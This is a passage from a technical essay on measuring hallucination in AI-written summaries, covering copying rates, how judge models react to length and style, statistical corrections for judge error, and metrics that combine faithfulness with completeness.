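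The baseline may be below the curve because it learned from all four quarters and mixes their styles. The curve flattens towards the top, so a mixture is less faithful than a uniform model with the same average copying rate. For example, a system that produced half its headlines in the style of Q1 and half in the style of Q4 would have a copying rate of 68.6% and a faithfulness of 80.5%, below the control value of 83.9% at that copying rate. A system can therefore fall below the curve even though each of its headlines is as faithful as a control model's.

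Each faithfulness score is based on 200 headlines, which gives it a standard error of about 1.4 to 2.4 points, depending on how often the three annotators agreed. So Loss Truncation's true score could easily be a little above the curve, and the selector's advantage on Gigaword is not conclusive by itself.

Matching on copying can also hide real improvements, since replacing an invented word with the right one from the source raises the copying rate. In an eight-word headline, a typical length for Gigaword, one such correction raises the rate by 12.5 points. This effect is probably minor for Loss Truncation. If Loss Truncation had only corrected one word in 3.8% of headlines, the average copying rate would have risen by about 0.5 points, but it rose by 3.4.

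The quarters may also differ in other ways. In Gigaword, the lengths of articles and headlines are nearly the same in all four. In Wikihow, the quarter with the most copying has longer source texts than the one with the least (92 words against 51) and shorter summaries (5.5 words against 7.6). A control model trained on the quarter with the most copying may therefore learn to write shorter summaries as well as to copy more.

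### Accuracy at a fixed amount of rewording

Dreyer and colleagues varied copying within a single model by changing only how it chooses its words. Their decoding rule multiplies the probability of a summary by a discount for every copied fragment:

discount = 2^(−|f|² ÷ h²)

With h set to 4, a copied four-word fragment halves the summary's probability, and an eight-word one divides it by 16. Two separate four-word fragments divide it only by four, so the rule mainly discourages long quotations. A smaller h penalises copying more strongly. Dividing the probability by the discount, instead of multiplying by it, rewards copying.

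They applied the rule to four BART models trained on news collections, in 17 combinations of model and setting. For each combination, annotators judged 600 summaries, or 10,200 in all. To keep the task manageable, they judged one randomly chosen sentence per summary, with longer sentences more likely to be picked. The factuality score is the percentage of these sentences that were consistent with the source. These are the results for the model trained on CNN/DailyMail.

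| Decoding rule | MINT | Factuality | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for copying, h = 2 | 9.7% | 94.8% | 66.5 |
| None | 17.6% | 91.2% | 66.7 |
| Penalty, h = 4 | 43.5% | 87.0% | 72.5 |
| Penalty, h = 2 | 70.8% | 76.7% | 74.7 |

The evidence that more rewording leads to more errors is stronger here than in a comparison between models, because every row uses the same documents and model weights. But the penalty pushes the model away from the words it would otherwise use, which may cause mistakes that it wouldn't make when rewording without the penalty.

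Dreyer and colleagues fit a trend line to each model's results and read off factuality at a MINT of 50%. The CNN/DailyMail model scores 84.4% there, while a model trained on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with heavily reworded one-sentence summaries, scores 56.7%. With ordinary decoding, they score 91.2% and 45.3%. Comparing the models at the same level of rewording reduces the gap from 46 points to 28, so copying accounts for less than half of the original gap. The 56.7% figure is an extrapolation, because the XSum model's MINT never fell below 55.8%, even with a strong reward for copying. Each model also summarised its own collection, so some of the remaining gap may come from the articles.

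### Whether rewording is worth an error

A trend line requires several runs of the same model. For a single set of summaries, Dreyer and colleagues propose an adjusted score, in which F is factuality and A is MINT:

adjusted score = (2F + A) ÷ 3

In the CNN/DailyMail results, this score rises from 66.5 to 74.7 as factuality falls from 94.8% to 76.7%. The best-scoring setting produces more than four times as many unsupported sentences as the worst-scoring one, 23.3% compared with 5.2%. It scores higher because MINT rises by 61 points, while the 18-point drop in factuality, counted twice, subtracts only 36. If factuality counted four times as much as MINT instead of twice, the order would reverse, with the more factual setting scoring 77.8 and the other 75.5.

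Dreyer and colleagues give factuality more weight than rewording because a summary must be accurate and errors can do social harm, while rewording is a desirable matter of style. They acknowledge that no weight is correct in advance, but say that it is common practice to give the more important measure double weight. They compare factuality to precision in a search engine, the share of results that are relevant. An engine can achieve high precision by returning very few results, so evaluators also measure recall, the share of relevant documents that it finds. Similarly, a summariser can achieve high factuality by copying.

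The analogy is weak because someone who uses a search engine wants the missing documents, whereas a reader may not mind that a summary uses the source's own words. A nurse who needs a drug dose from a patient's notes gains nothing from seeing it rephrased. Recall corresponds more closely to completeness, because information is what a cautious summariser most often withholds. Rewording is a matter of taste unless it helps the reader, and using the adjusted score means assuming that rewording always helps, by a fixed amount per point.

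Some evidence suggests that readers benefit from rewording. Dreyer and colleagues asked people to compare ordinary summaries with those written under the milder penalty, h = 4. For CNN/DailyMail, 46.5% found the reworded summary more informative and 36.5% preferred the ordinary one. Preferences on coherence were nearly even, at 39.2% and 36.7%. For XSum, where the ordinary summaries were already heavily reworded, about 65% saw no difference, and slightly more of the rest preferred the ordinary version. The comparison didn't include the strong penalty that received the highest adjusted score, so these preferences support only moderate rewording.

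In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), people rated answers to questions that ranged from lists of quotations to freely written text. Freer writing raised perceived usefulness by as much as 200%, but it lowered the share of properly cited sentences by as much as 50%, and people took up to three times as long to check the cited information. The freer answers were also more concise or added information, so rewording alone may not explain the gain in usefulness. Even so, the value of rewording depends on whether the reader wants an explanation or something easy to check.

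Readers differ in how much they value rephrasing, so publishing the hallucination rate and the copying rate separately is more informative than combining them. A hospital that is happy with quotations can then accept a drop in hallucinations that comes entirely from copying. A developer who wants a model to explain legal documents in plain language can look for a drop at the same copying rate.

### Copying in newer models

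The control-curve and decoding experiments used BART, which makes far more mistakes when rewording than current models do. As models get better at rewording, there are fewer errors for copying to prevent, so the control curve should become flatter. Even among older systems, the model that copied more wasn't always more faithful. Durmus and colleagues had people judge CNN/DailyMail summary sentences, leaving out exact copies. They judged 95% of BERTSUM's sentences faithful, compared with 70% for PGC, an earlier model, even though BERTSUM's sentences contained about three times the share of novel three-word sequences.

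The link between copying and faithfulness persisted in early large language models. Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, hired experts to check summaries by GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL. The rank correlation between copying and factuality was 0.61 for news, 0.38 for legal bills and 0.16 for medical papers. The correlation may be low for medical papers because those summaries had few errors, so their factuality varied little.

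For later models, much of the evidence comes from question answering. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' answers to 839 questions and found fewer hallucinations in models that copied more from the supplied text. It also tested prompts that encourage copying, the strictest of which has the model select relevant sentences and put them in order. With that prompt, DeepSeek-V3 scored 92.9 on one automatic measure of faithfulness and 75.5 on another, compared with 59.6 and 56.4 with a prompt that asks for answers based on the text.

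Some of that gain may come from the scorers, which can favour copied wording. Answers made of source sentences should be almost entirely supported, so a score of 75.5 suggests that either the model did not copy as instructed or the scorer rejects some supported text.

Iyer and Caragea tested a similar idea on summaries. Their method adds a constant to the model's raw score for any word fragment that would continue a two-fragment sequence from the source. For Llama 3.1 8B the constant is 3, which makes such a fragment about 20 times more likely relative to fragments that don't get the constant. On CNN/DailyMail, the share of Llama's output that also occurs in the source rose from 86% to 91%.

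Iyer and Caragea then compared 50 pairs of summaries by hand. The version with more copying was more faithful in 18% of pairs and less faithful in 8%, with no difference in the other 74%. They call this a significant improvement, but it was more faithful in only nine pairs and less faithful in four. If the method made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time. They accept somewhat less rewording in exchange for greater faithfulness, and they found no loss of readability. Without a control that copies as much by other means, such as a prompt asking for the source's wording, the comparison can't show whether choosing these particular sequences helps.

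Recent models still have plenty of room to vary in how much they copy. In *Not too long do read* (2025), which studies very short summaries of scientific abstracts, human writers used more novel wording than every model tested, including Llama 4 and gpt-oss. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025), GPT-5 had the best automatic faithfulness scores among several OpenAI models and prompting strategies. Across the conditions tested, higher faithfulness went with lower similarity to human-written summaries (a correlation of −0.685). This could be because the more faithful systems copied more closely, or because their summaries differed in content or style. Telling these explanations apart would require the copying rate of each system's summaries.

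A researcher can build a control curve for a current model without training anything. The model summarises the same documents with several plain prompts, which might ask for quotations, light editing or entirely new wording, and the researcher plots the hallucination rate against the copying rate for each prompt. An intervention that only encourages copying should land near the curve through these points, while one that makes the model reword more accurately should have a lower hallucination rate than the curve predicts. However, the prompts may also change which facts the model includes. Names and figures are hard to reword, so the copying rate can rise just because a summary contains more of them.

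## When the judge reacts to length and style

Judges may make more mistakes on long, hedged or heavily reworded summaries than on short, plain ones. An intervention that changes how a model writes can therefore change the measured hallucination rate even if the true rate stays the same. Mistakes can occur when a program splits a summary into claims, or when the judge decides whether the source supports each claim.

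### How wording changes the number of claims

Even if both conditions use the same splitter, it may treat their styles of writing differently. The detailed summary of the Harwick story makes ten claims, two of them unsupported. Suppose a rewrite packed the eight supported claims into denser sentences, and the splitter counted each pair as one claim. It would find four supported claims and two unsupported ones, so the per-claim rate would rise from 20% to 33% although the facts were the same.

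The number of claims found in a text can vary a lot with the method used to split it. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) split the same biographies by six methods and counted only the claims that the original sentences made. The average ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 claims per biography, and the measured share of claims supported by Wikipedia also changed with the method. Splitters can also add claims that the text never made or miss ones that it did, and these errors then count for or against the model that wrote the text. Wanner and colleagues varied the splitter but not the writing, so their figures don't show how much a change of style would affect the results.

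*AnomalyJev* (2026) tests the effect of style directly, but on explanations of defects in images. Four systems extracted claims from 150 explanations and from paraphrases of them. The best system gave the right result for 93% of the paraphrases, and the worst for 59%. When an explanation mentioned a defect without naming its type, one system always invented a specific type, because all its training examples named one. A claim splitter that did this to summaries would turn vague statements into specific, unsupported ones.

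Hedged sentences and opinions are another source of variation, because splitters follow different rules for anything that isn't a plain fact. The prompt in *TriQua* (2026) keeps only checkable content and turns a reported opinion into a claim that the opinion exists. Such rules can affect a fair amount of text. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024), about one sentence in seven was not factual, and most of those were opinions or instructions.

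Suppose the Harwick summary had hedged its two wrong claims, saying that the county "may" pay the full bill and that Price "perhaps" warned about lost trade. A splitter that drops uncertain statements would leave eight claims, all supported, for a hallucination rate of 0%. One that removes only the hedges would leave ten claims, two of them wrong, for a rate of 20%. The rules in *Retromorphic Testing* keep the hedge in the claim and let the judge decide how to score it.

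Researchers disagree about whether hedging a claim changes its factual content. The auditing prompt in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) treats "the bank made an error" and "I think the bank may have made an error" as factually different, but the guidelines in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) treat "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as the same claim. Most of the judges tested in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) penalised hedges that didn't affect correctness, especially those that expressed doubt.

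Current models differ in how much they hedge. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) used automatic coders to track what happened to each claim when GPT models rewrote a text. In a check on 762 claims, all three coders found that GPT-6 Astra retracted and softened the most, though one found only a small lead in softening.

### False alarms on longer answers

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested whether removing extra material changes a judge's verdict. They took 140 answers to factual questions that two human annotators had both marked as free of hallucinations. GPT-5.6 Sol then cut each answer to its core only by deleting words. For example, it cut remarks on parrots, vocal cords and being a helpful AI from an answer about talking animals.

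People then compared every shortened answer with the original, without seeing the reference answer or the judge's verdict. They rejected two, which left 138 pairs. The average answer length had fallen from 48.4 words to 15.6.

GPT-5 mini judged both versions with the same prompt. It wrongly flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Forty-five verdicts changed from hallucinated to clean, and four changed the other way.

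Length alone may not explain the 30-point drop. The judge was prompted to check faithfulness to a short reference answer, whereas the annotators looked only for false statements, so the judge flagged true additions that the annotators had accepted. In summarisation, such additions usually do count as hallucinations, so the drop is not an estimate of how much length would bias a judge of summaries.

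Another part of the study is better evidence of uneven judging. GPT-5 mini judged three models' answers to the same 300 questions. Its prompt asked about factual errors, which the annotators had also looked for. The last two columns below come from the judge's error counts. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that the judge caught, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passed.

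| Answers by | Rate, human labels | Rate, judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 34.7% | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 42.7% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 53.7% | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The judge caught hallucinations about equally often whichever model had written the answer. But it wrongly flagged 6% of Gemma's good answers and 22% of Mistral's, which widened the gap between the two models from 13 points to 19. Mistral's answers were longer, which may be why, but they probably differed in other ways too.

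### The same facts in other words

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o edit summaries of long documents in seven ways. Six edits changed the wording, with instructions to keep the meaning and leave nothing out. The seventh added an unrelated sentence from the source. Six automatic metrics then scored every version. These are the average scores for summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments, where higher means more faithful.

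| Version | BARTScore | MiniCheck | SummaC-Conv | SummaC-ZS | AlignScore | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrased | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Simpler sentences | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| More concise | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Synonyms | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
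| Less varied vocabulary | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Equivalent negatives | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Added source sentence | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

MiniCheck and UniEval scores barely change with most of the edits, but they fall by half when a summary expresses the same facts through negatives ("the bridge will not stay open" for "the bridge will close"). AlignScore gives the simplified summaries 0.56 and the paraphrased ones 0.38. A prompt asking for simple sentences could therefore score 0.18 higher than one asking for fresh wording, even if both produced the same facts. For comparison, Yang and colleagues measured a gain of 0.044 for AdaCAD, using a different scorer.

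The shifts were mostly smaller for science-fiction stories and computer science papers, where paraphrasing moved AlignScore by only 0.02 and 0.01, but negatives still cut UniEval's score by more than half. Some of the drops may reflect real factual errors, because negation is easy to get wrong and nobody checked by hand that GPT-4o had preserved the facts. The added sentence also changes the content by giving the summary one more supported statement.

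A researcher can run a similar test on an intervention by rewriting summaries from one condition in the style of the other, having people confirm that the facts are the same, and comparing the judge's verdicts on the originals and the rewrites. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* reports a flip rate, the share of claims whose verdict changes in either direction. The net change matters more when comparing hallucination rates, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. In the shortening experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, 36% of verdicts flipped and the net change was 30 percentage points.

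### Length as a hallucination detector

Answer length alone predicts hallucination labels about as well as some purpose-built detectors, according to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025). The paper scores each detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. For answers by Mistral 7B to three sets of factual questions, the average length of several sampled answers scored 0.713. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, scored 0.732, and perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, scored 0.635. For Llama 3.1 8B, length scored 0.721, and the other two scored 0.773 and 0.784.

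GPT-4o mini labeled the answers in this test. Longer answers may have been wrong more often, or GPT-4o mini may have been more likely to reject answers because they were long. Only human labels could distinguish between these explanations. If length predicts the judge's verdicts much better than it predicts human verdicts on the same answers, the judge is probably reacting to length.

The fault is clearly in the labels when they come from ROUGE, an older measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual pass mark, whether or not they were correct. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, the measured detection score on one set of questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although repetition adds no facts.

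Judges can also favour long texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), language models compared pairs of news summaries and chose the longer one in most of the comparisons where they picked a winner. This doesn't contradict the false alarms on long answers, because the models were choosing the better summary rather than checking claims. But researchers can't assume they know the direction of the bias and subtract a standard amount.

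### How judge errors create a difference

A simple model shows how much uneven judging can matter. Let p be the true share of unsupported claims. The judge flags some of the unsupported claims, correctly, and some of the supported ones, wrongly:

measured rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose that in both conditions 3% of claims are unsupported and the judge flags 80% of those. The judge's specificity is 0.99 on the terse summaries one prompt produces and 0.95 on the wordy summaries the other produces.

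| Per 1,000 claims | Terse summaries | Wordy summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 30 | 30 |
| Unsupported claims flagged | 24 | 24 |
| Supported claims | 970 | 970 |
| Supported claims flagged | 9.7 | 48.5 |
| Measured rate | 3.4% | 7.3% |

The wordy summaries appear to contain more than twice as many hallucinations, but the entire difference comes from the judge. The judge's specificity matters most because there are 32 supported claims for every unsupported one. Lowering its sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 would reduce the measured rate by only 0.6 points.

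Uneven judging can also hide an improvement. If a new prompt cut the true rate from 3% to 1% but lowered the judge's specificity from 0.99 to 0.97, the measured rate would rise from 3.4% to 3.8%.

A judge that errs equally in both conditions gets the direction of the difference right but understates its size:

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, halving the true rate from 3% to 1.5% would lower the measured rate by only 35%, from 3.4% to 2.2%.

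### Recovering the true rate

Solving the first equation for p gives

p = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the terse summaries, the corrected rate is (0.0337 − 0.01) ÷ 0.79, and for the wordy ones it is (0.0725 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75. Both equal 0.03, so the false difference disappears.

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction (1978), which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges. (That paper measures the share of correct answers, so its "sensitivity" is what this section calls specificity, and vice versa.) *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the judge flags a larger share of bad outputs than of good ones. The correction can also produce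 impossible values. For example, a measured rate of 0.8% with a specificity of 0.99 gives a negative hallucination rate, because a judge with that specificity would be expected to flag 1% of claims even if none were hallucinated.

The correction works only with the right error rates for each condition. If the researcher estimated the error rates on the terse summaries and applied them to both conditions, the corrected rate for the wordy summaries would be (0.0725 − 0.01) ÷ 0.79, or 7.9%. The false gap would grow from 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points.

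The same thing happens with the figures from Valjakka and colleagues. Correcting Mistral's measured rate of 53.7% with the judge's error rates for Gemma gives 63.1%, which is further from the human figure of 51.0% than the uncorrected rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case from a comparison of Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology exam questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with error rates shared across the two models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was very poor at grading Gemma's answers, so this is close to a worst case. But the shared correction also turned a tie into an 8.9-point deficit on maths questions, where the judge was better and its overall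 quality did not clearly differ between the models.

### Auditing each condition

To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to check a sample of claims from each condition. The sample must include claims that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged ones can't show how many unsupported claims it missed. The people checking should not know which condition a claim came from or how the judge labeled it. They also need to use the study's definition of hallucination, or the corrected rates will measure the wrong quantity.

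Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's two error rates for each model, along with sensitivity + specificity − 1 as a summary of the judge's quality. If that summary differs between models, the comparison may be biased, but it can also be biased when the values are equal. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 scores 0.75, as does one with 0.76 and 0.99. If the true hallucination rate were 3%, the first would measure 7.3% and the second 3.3%.

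An audit of limited size gives uncertain error rates, and that uncertainty carries over into the corrected hallucination rate. Let m be the measured rate, n the number of claims judged, and a₁ and a₀ the numbers of unsupported and supported claims in the audit. Lee and colleagues derive a standard error that, in this section's terms, is

√( m(1 − m) ÷ n + p² × sens(1 − sens) ÷ a₁ + (1 − p)² × spec(1 − spec) ÷ a₀ ) ÷ (sens + spec − 1)

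The last two terms under the root come from the audit, and judging more claims doesn't reduce them. Suppose the judge checks 10,000 claims per condition and people audit a random 500 of them, finding about 15 unsupported. The standard error is then 1.4 points for the wordy summaries' corrected rate of 3%, and 1.6 points for the corrected difference between the conditions. The uncorrected difference of 3.9 points has a standard error of only 0.3 points, so the false result would look far more certain than the corrected one.

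Resampling is an alternative to the formula, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers make similar points. In an audit of 164 pairs, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers drew a new set of papers and new values for the two error rates 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They acknowledge that they had to assume the same error rates for all 65,704 pairs.

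Human labels also contain errors, but the correction treats the labels as the truth. If the auditors wrongly reject 1% of supported claims, they will measure a true hallucination rate of 3% as nearly 4%. If they make this mistake more often on wordy summaries, the correction will preserve part of the bias it should remove.

### Prediction-powered inference

With 500 human labels per condition, a researcher could ignore the judge and report the share of audited claims that people found unsupported. The standard error would be about 0.8 points, compared with 1.4 points for the Rogan–Gladen correction on the wordy summaries. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, and for every judge, the human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the correction.

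Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's labels with the human audit. In its basic form, it takes the judge's rate on all claims and adds the human rate minus the judge's rate on the audited claims. Suppose the judge flags 7.25% of all claims in the wordy summaries. On the audited claims, the judge flags 7.6% and people find 3.0% unsupported. The estimated rate of unsupported claims is then 7.25 + (3.0 − 7.6), or 2.65%.

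A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative audit sample:

estimate = human rate in audit + λ × (judge's rate on all claims − judge's rate in audit)

The weight λ is larger when the judge's verdicts track the human ones closely. For the wordy summaries, the best value is about 0.3, which gives 3.0 + 0.3 × (7.25 − 7.6), or 2.9%. If the judge is useless, λ approaches zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction becomes very unstable in that case because it divides by a number near zero.

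These are the standard errors in percentage points for the running example, assuming independent claims.

| Method | Terse | Wordy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (biased) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Human audit alone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| PPI++ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

PPI++ is the most precise of the methods that remove the bias, but it still could not reliably detect a fall in the true rate from 3% to 1.5%. It also did best in Fiedler's tests. On the biology questions, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its confidence interval excluded the true value.

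The two methods need different kinds of audit. Prediction-powered inference requires a random sample of claims from the condition it is estimating. If the audited claims contain a larger share of errors than the rest, the estimate is biased, as Lee and colleagues show in simulations. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, a researcher can include extra errors in the audit to measure sensitivity more precisely, provided the judge is as likely to catch them as the errors in the study. Neither method makes it safe to reuse one condition's audit for another. Fiedler proves that prediction-powered inference with a shared audit becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction, so it depends on the judge having the same error rates in both conditions.

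## Scoring faithfulness together with completeness

Even with a perfect judge, a model can lower its hallucination rate by leaving facts out, because an omitted fact can't be wrong. Some judges ignore omissions by design. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the prompt of a judge in everyday use for AI-written clinical notes. Under that prompt, information missing from a note is not an error, so a note that recorded only the patient's cough would pass.

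Researchers can make omissions lower a summary's score by penalising short answers, giving credit for each supported claim, disqualifying unhelpful answers, or checking every summary against the same list of facts.

### A penalty for very short answers

*FActScore*, the biography test mentioned earlier, measures the share of facts in an answer that Wikipedia supports. This is a measure of precision and ignores recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes. The paper gives the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. It recommends reporting the score with the share of prompts the model answered and the average number of facts per answer.

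The software released with the *FActScore* paper also applies a length penalty. According to its documentation, the penalty lowers the score of any answer with fewer than 10 facts (about two sentences). Users can change the threshold or turn the penalty off. The penalty usually doesn't change how systems rank unless one of them consistently writes overly short answers.

The penalty therefore catches only extreme cases. The brief Harwick summary, with five claims, would lose points, but a prompt that cut summaries from 40 claims to 12 would not. Unsupported claims also count toward the threshold, so an invented claim can help a short answer reach it.

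These results from the documentation show how much the score leaves out. The last column is approximate because it is the product of the previous two.

| Model | Prompts answered | Facts per answer | Supported | Supported facts per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.2% | 60.8 | 73.1% | 44 |
| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 37.0 | 71.6% | 26 |
| Alpaca 13B | 100% | 16.6 | 47.7% | 8 |
| Vicuna 13B | 76.6% | 50.9 | 46.6% | 24 |

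Alpaca and Vicuna, two early open models, have almost the same precision, but Vicuna's answers contain three times as many supported facts and three times as many unsupported ones. Both models average well over 10 facts, so the penalty does little to separate them.

### F1@K

SAFE, an automatic fact-checker for long answers published in 2024, introduced a score that rewards supported claims up to a target number K. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted it for a wider range of tasks. If S is the number of supported claims in an answer and U the number of unsupported ones, then

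precision = S ÷ (S + U)

recall = min(S ÷ K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. Suppose one summary makes 10 claims with no errors, and another makes 40 claims with 4 errors.

| | Precision | Recall, K = 10 | F1, K = 10 | Recall, K = 30 | F1, K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims, no errors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
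| 40 claims, 4 errors | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The short summary ranks higher if K is 11 or less and the long one if K is 12 or more, so the ranking depends on the choice of K.

*VERISCORE* sets K to the median number of claims across all models' answers for a given kind of task, so each score depends on which other systems are in the test. With only the two summaries above, the median is 25, and the scores are 0.57 and 0.95. If the researcher adds two more conditions whose summaries contain 10 claims each, the median falls to 10 and the short summary scores higher than the long one, although neither has changed. Fixing K in advance is safer when testing an intervention. K should also depend on the document, since a 130-word story like the one about the Harwick bridge doesn't contain 30 facts worth repeating.

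F1@K also encourages guessing. As long as S is no higher than K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S ÷ (S + U + K)

Adding a claim then raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The summary with 10 correct claims scores 0.50 at K = 30, so any further claim with more than a 25% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. If the model added 10 claims and only 4 were supported, the score would rise to 0.56 while the per-claim hallucination rate rose from zero to 30%. Once S reaches K, extra claims no longer increase recall, so the score depends only on precision.

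F1@K counts every supported claim equally, including the vague and repeated ones discussed earlier. It therefore measures how much a summary contains but not whether it includes the important information.

### Disqualifying unhelpful answers

A gate is a check that an answer must pass before its accuracy counts. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one in a test that asks models to summarise documents, rewrite them or answer questions about them. In one example, a model is asked for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and it answers that wind energy is renewable and clean, with "some challenges too". The document supports this answer, but the answer is useless.

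Three judge models decide whether each answer does what the user asked. If all three reject an answer, it counts as inaccurate even if the document supports every word. This rule lowered the nine models' average scores by between 0.4 and 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which fell from 85.6% to 83.6%. The gaps between these two models, before and after the rule, are smaller than the margins of error, so the change in rank may mean little.

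The gate probably misses most unhelpful answers. On 450 test answers, the three judges were wrong about 63%, 74% and 81% of one class. Jacovi and colleagues don't say which class this was, but the gate's small effect on scores suggests that it was the unhelpful answers. If so, the gate can have caught at most 19% of them, because all three judges must agree and one missed 81%. Jacovi and colleagues required agreement in order to remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on accuracy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the gate in a newer version of the test, with different judges and a different prompt.

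Ravichander and colleagues use a simpler gate in *HALOGEN*, a utility score that is zero if the model declines to summarise and otherwise one minus the share of unsupported claims. Falcon 40B has a lower hallucination rate than RedPajama 3B on summarisation, 14% against 16%, but it summarised only 90% of the articles, so its utility is 0.77 compared with RedPajama's 0.84. However, a summary with a single correct sentence still gets a utility of 1, and they acknowledge that their measures don't cover completeness. They also analysed summarisation errors only for models with a utility of at least 0.85, which excluded four of the 14.

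A gate can distort a comparison by removing different documents in each condition. Suppose a model summarises 1,000 articles, 200 of them hard. With its ordinary prompt, it hallucinates in 40 of the easy summaries and 60 of the hard ones. With a cautious prompt, it writes one vague but supported sentence about each of 150 hard articles that are typical of the 200, and summarises the rest as before. The number of summaries containing a hallucination falls from 100 to 55.

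| Treatment of the vague summaries | Ordinary prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 10.0% | 5.5% |
| Gate catches all, researcher leaves them out | 10.0% | 55 of 850, or 6.5% |
| Gate catches all, researcher counts them as failures | 10.0% | 205 of 1,000, or 20.5% |
| Gate catches one in five, researcher counts them as failures | 10.0% | 85 of 1,000, or 8.5% |

Leaving out the disqualified summaries makes the cautious prompt look better only because it removes most of the hard articles. Counting those summaries as failures keeps all 1,000 articles, but the result depends on how many vague summaries the gate catches. If the gate misses four out of five, the cautious prompt still looks better. As with refusals, restricting the comparison to the 850 articles that pass in both conditions gives a hallucination rate of 6.5% for each.

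A gate also does nothing about a summary that is good enough to pass but leaves out half of the important facts.

### A fixed list of facts

The researcher can instead write down the source's key facts once and check every summary against the same list. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, define a key fact as a short sentence that conveys a single important piece of information and mentions at most two or three entities. A language model checks each sentence of a summary for errors and matches the sentences to the key facts. *FineSurE* then calculates three scores:

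faithfulness = sentences without an error ÷ all sentences in the summary

completeness = key facts the summary conveys ÷ all key facts

conciseness = sentences that convey a key fact ÷ all sentences in the summary

Only completeness has a denominator that the summariser can't change. But as *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) points out, matching key facts doesn't directly measure faithfulness. Matching is also yes-or-no, so a summary that gets a key fact wrong can receive the same mark as one that omits it. A researcher can separate these cases by marking each fact as stated correctly, distorted or omitted. Here is a list of ten key facts for the Harwick story.

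| Key fact | Detailed summary | Brief summary |
|---|---|---|
| The council will close the Mill Lane bridge | correct | correct |
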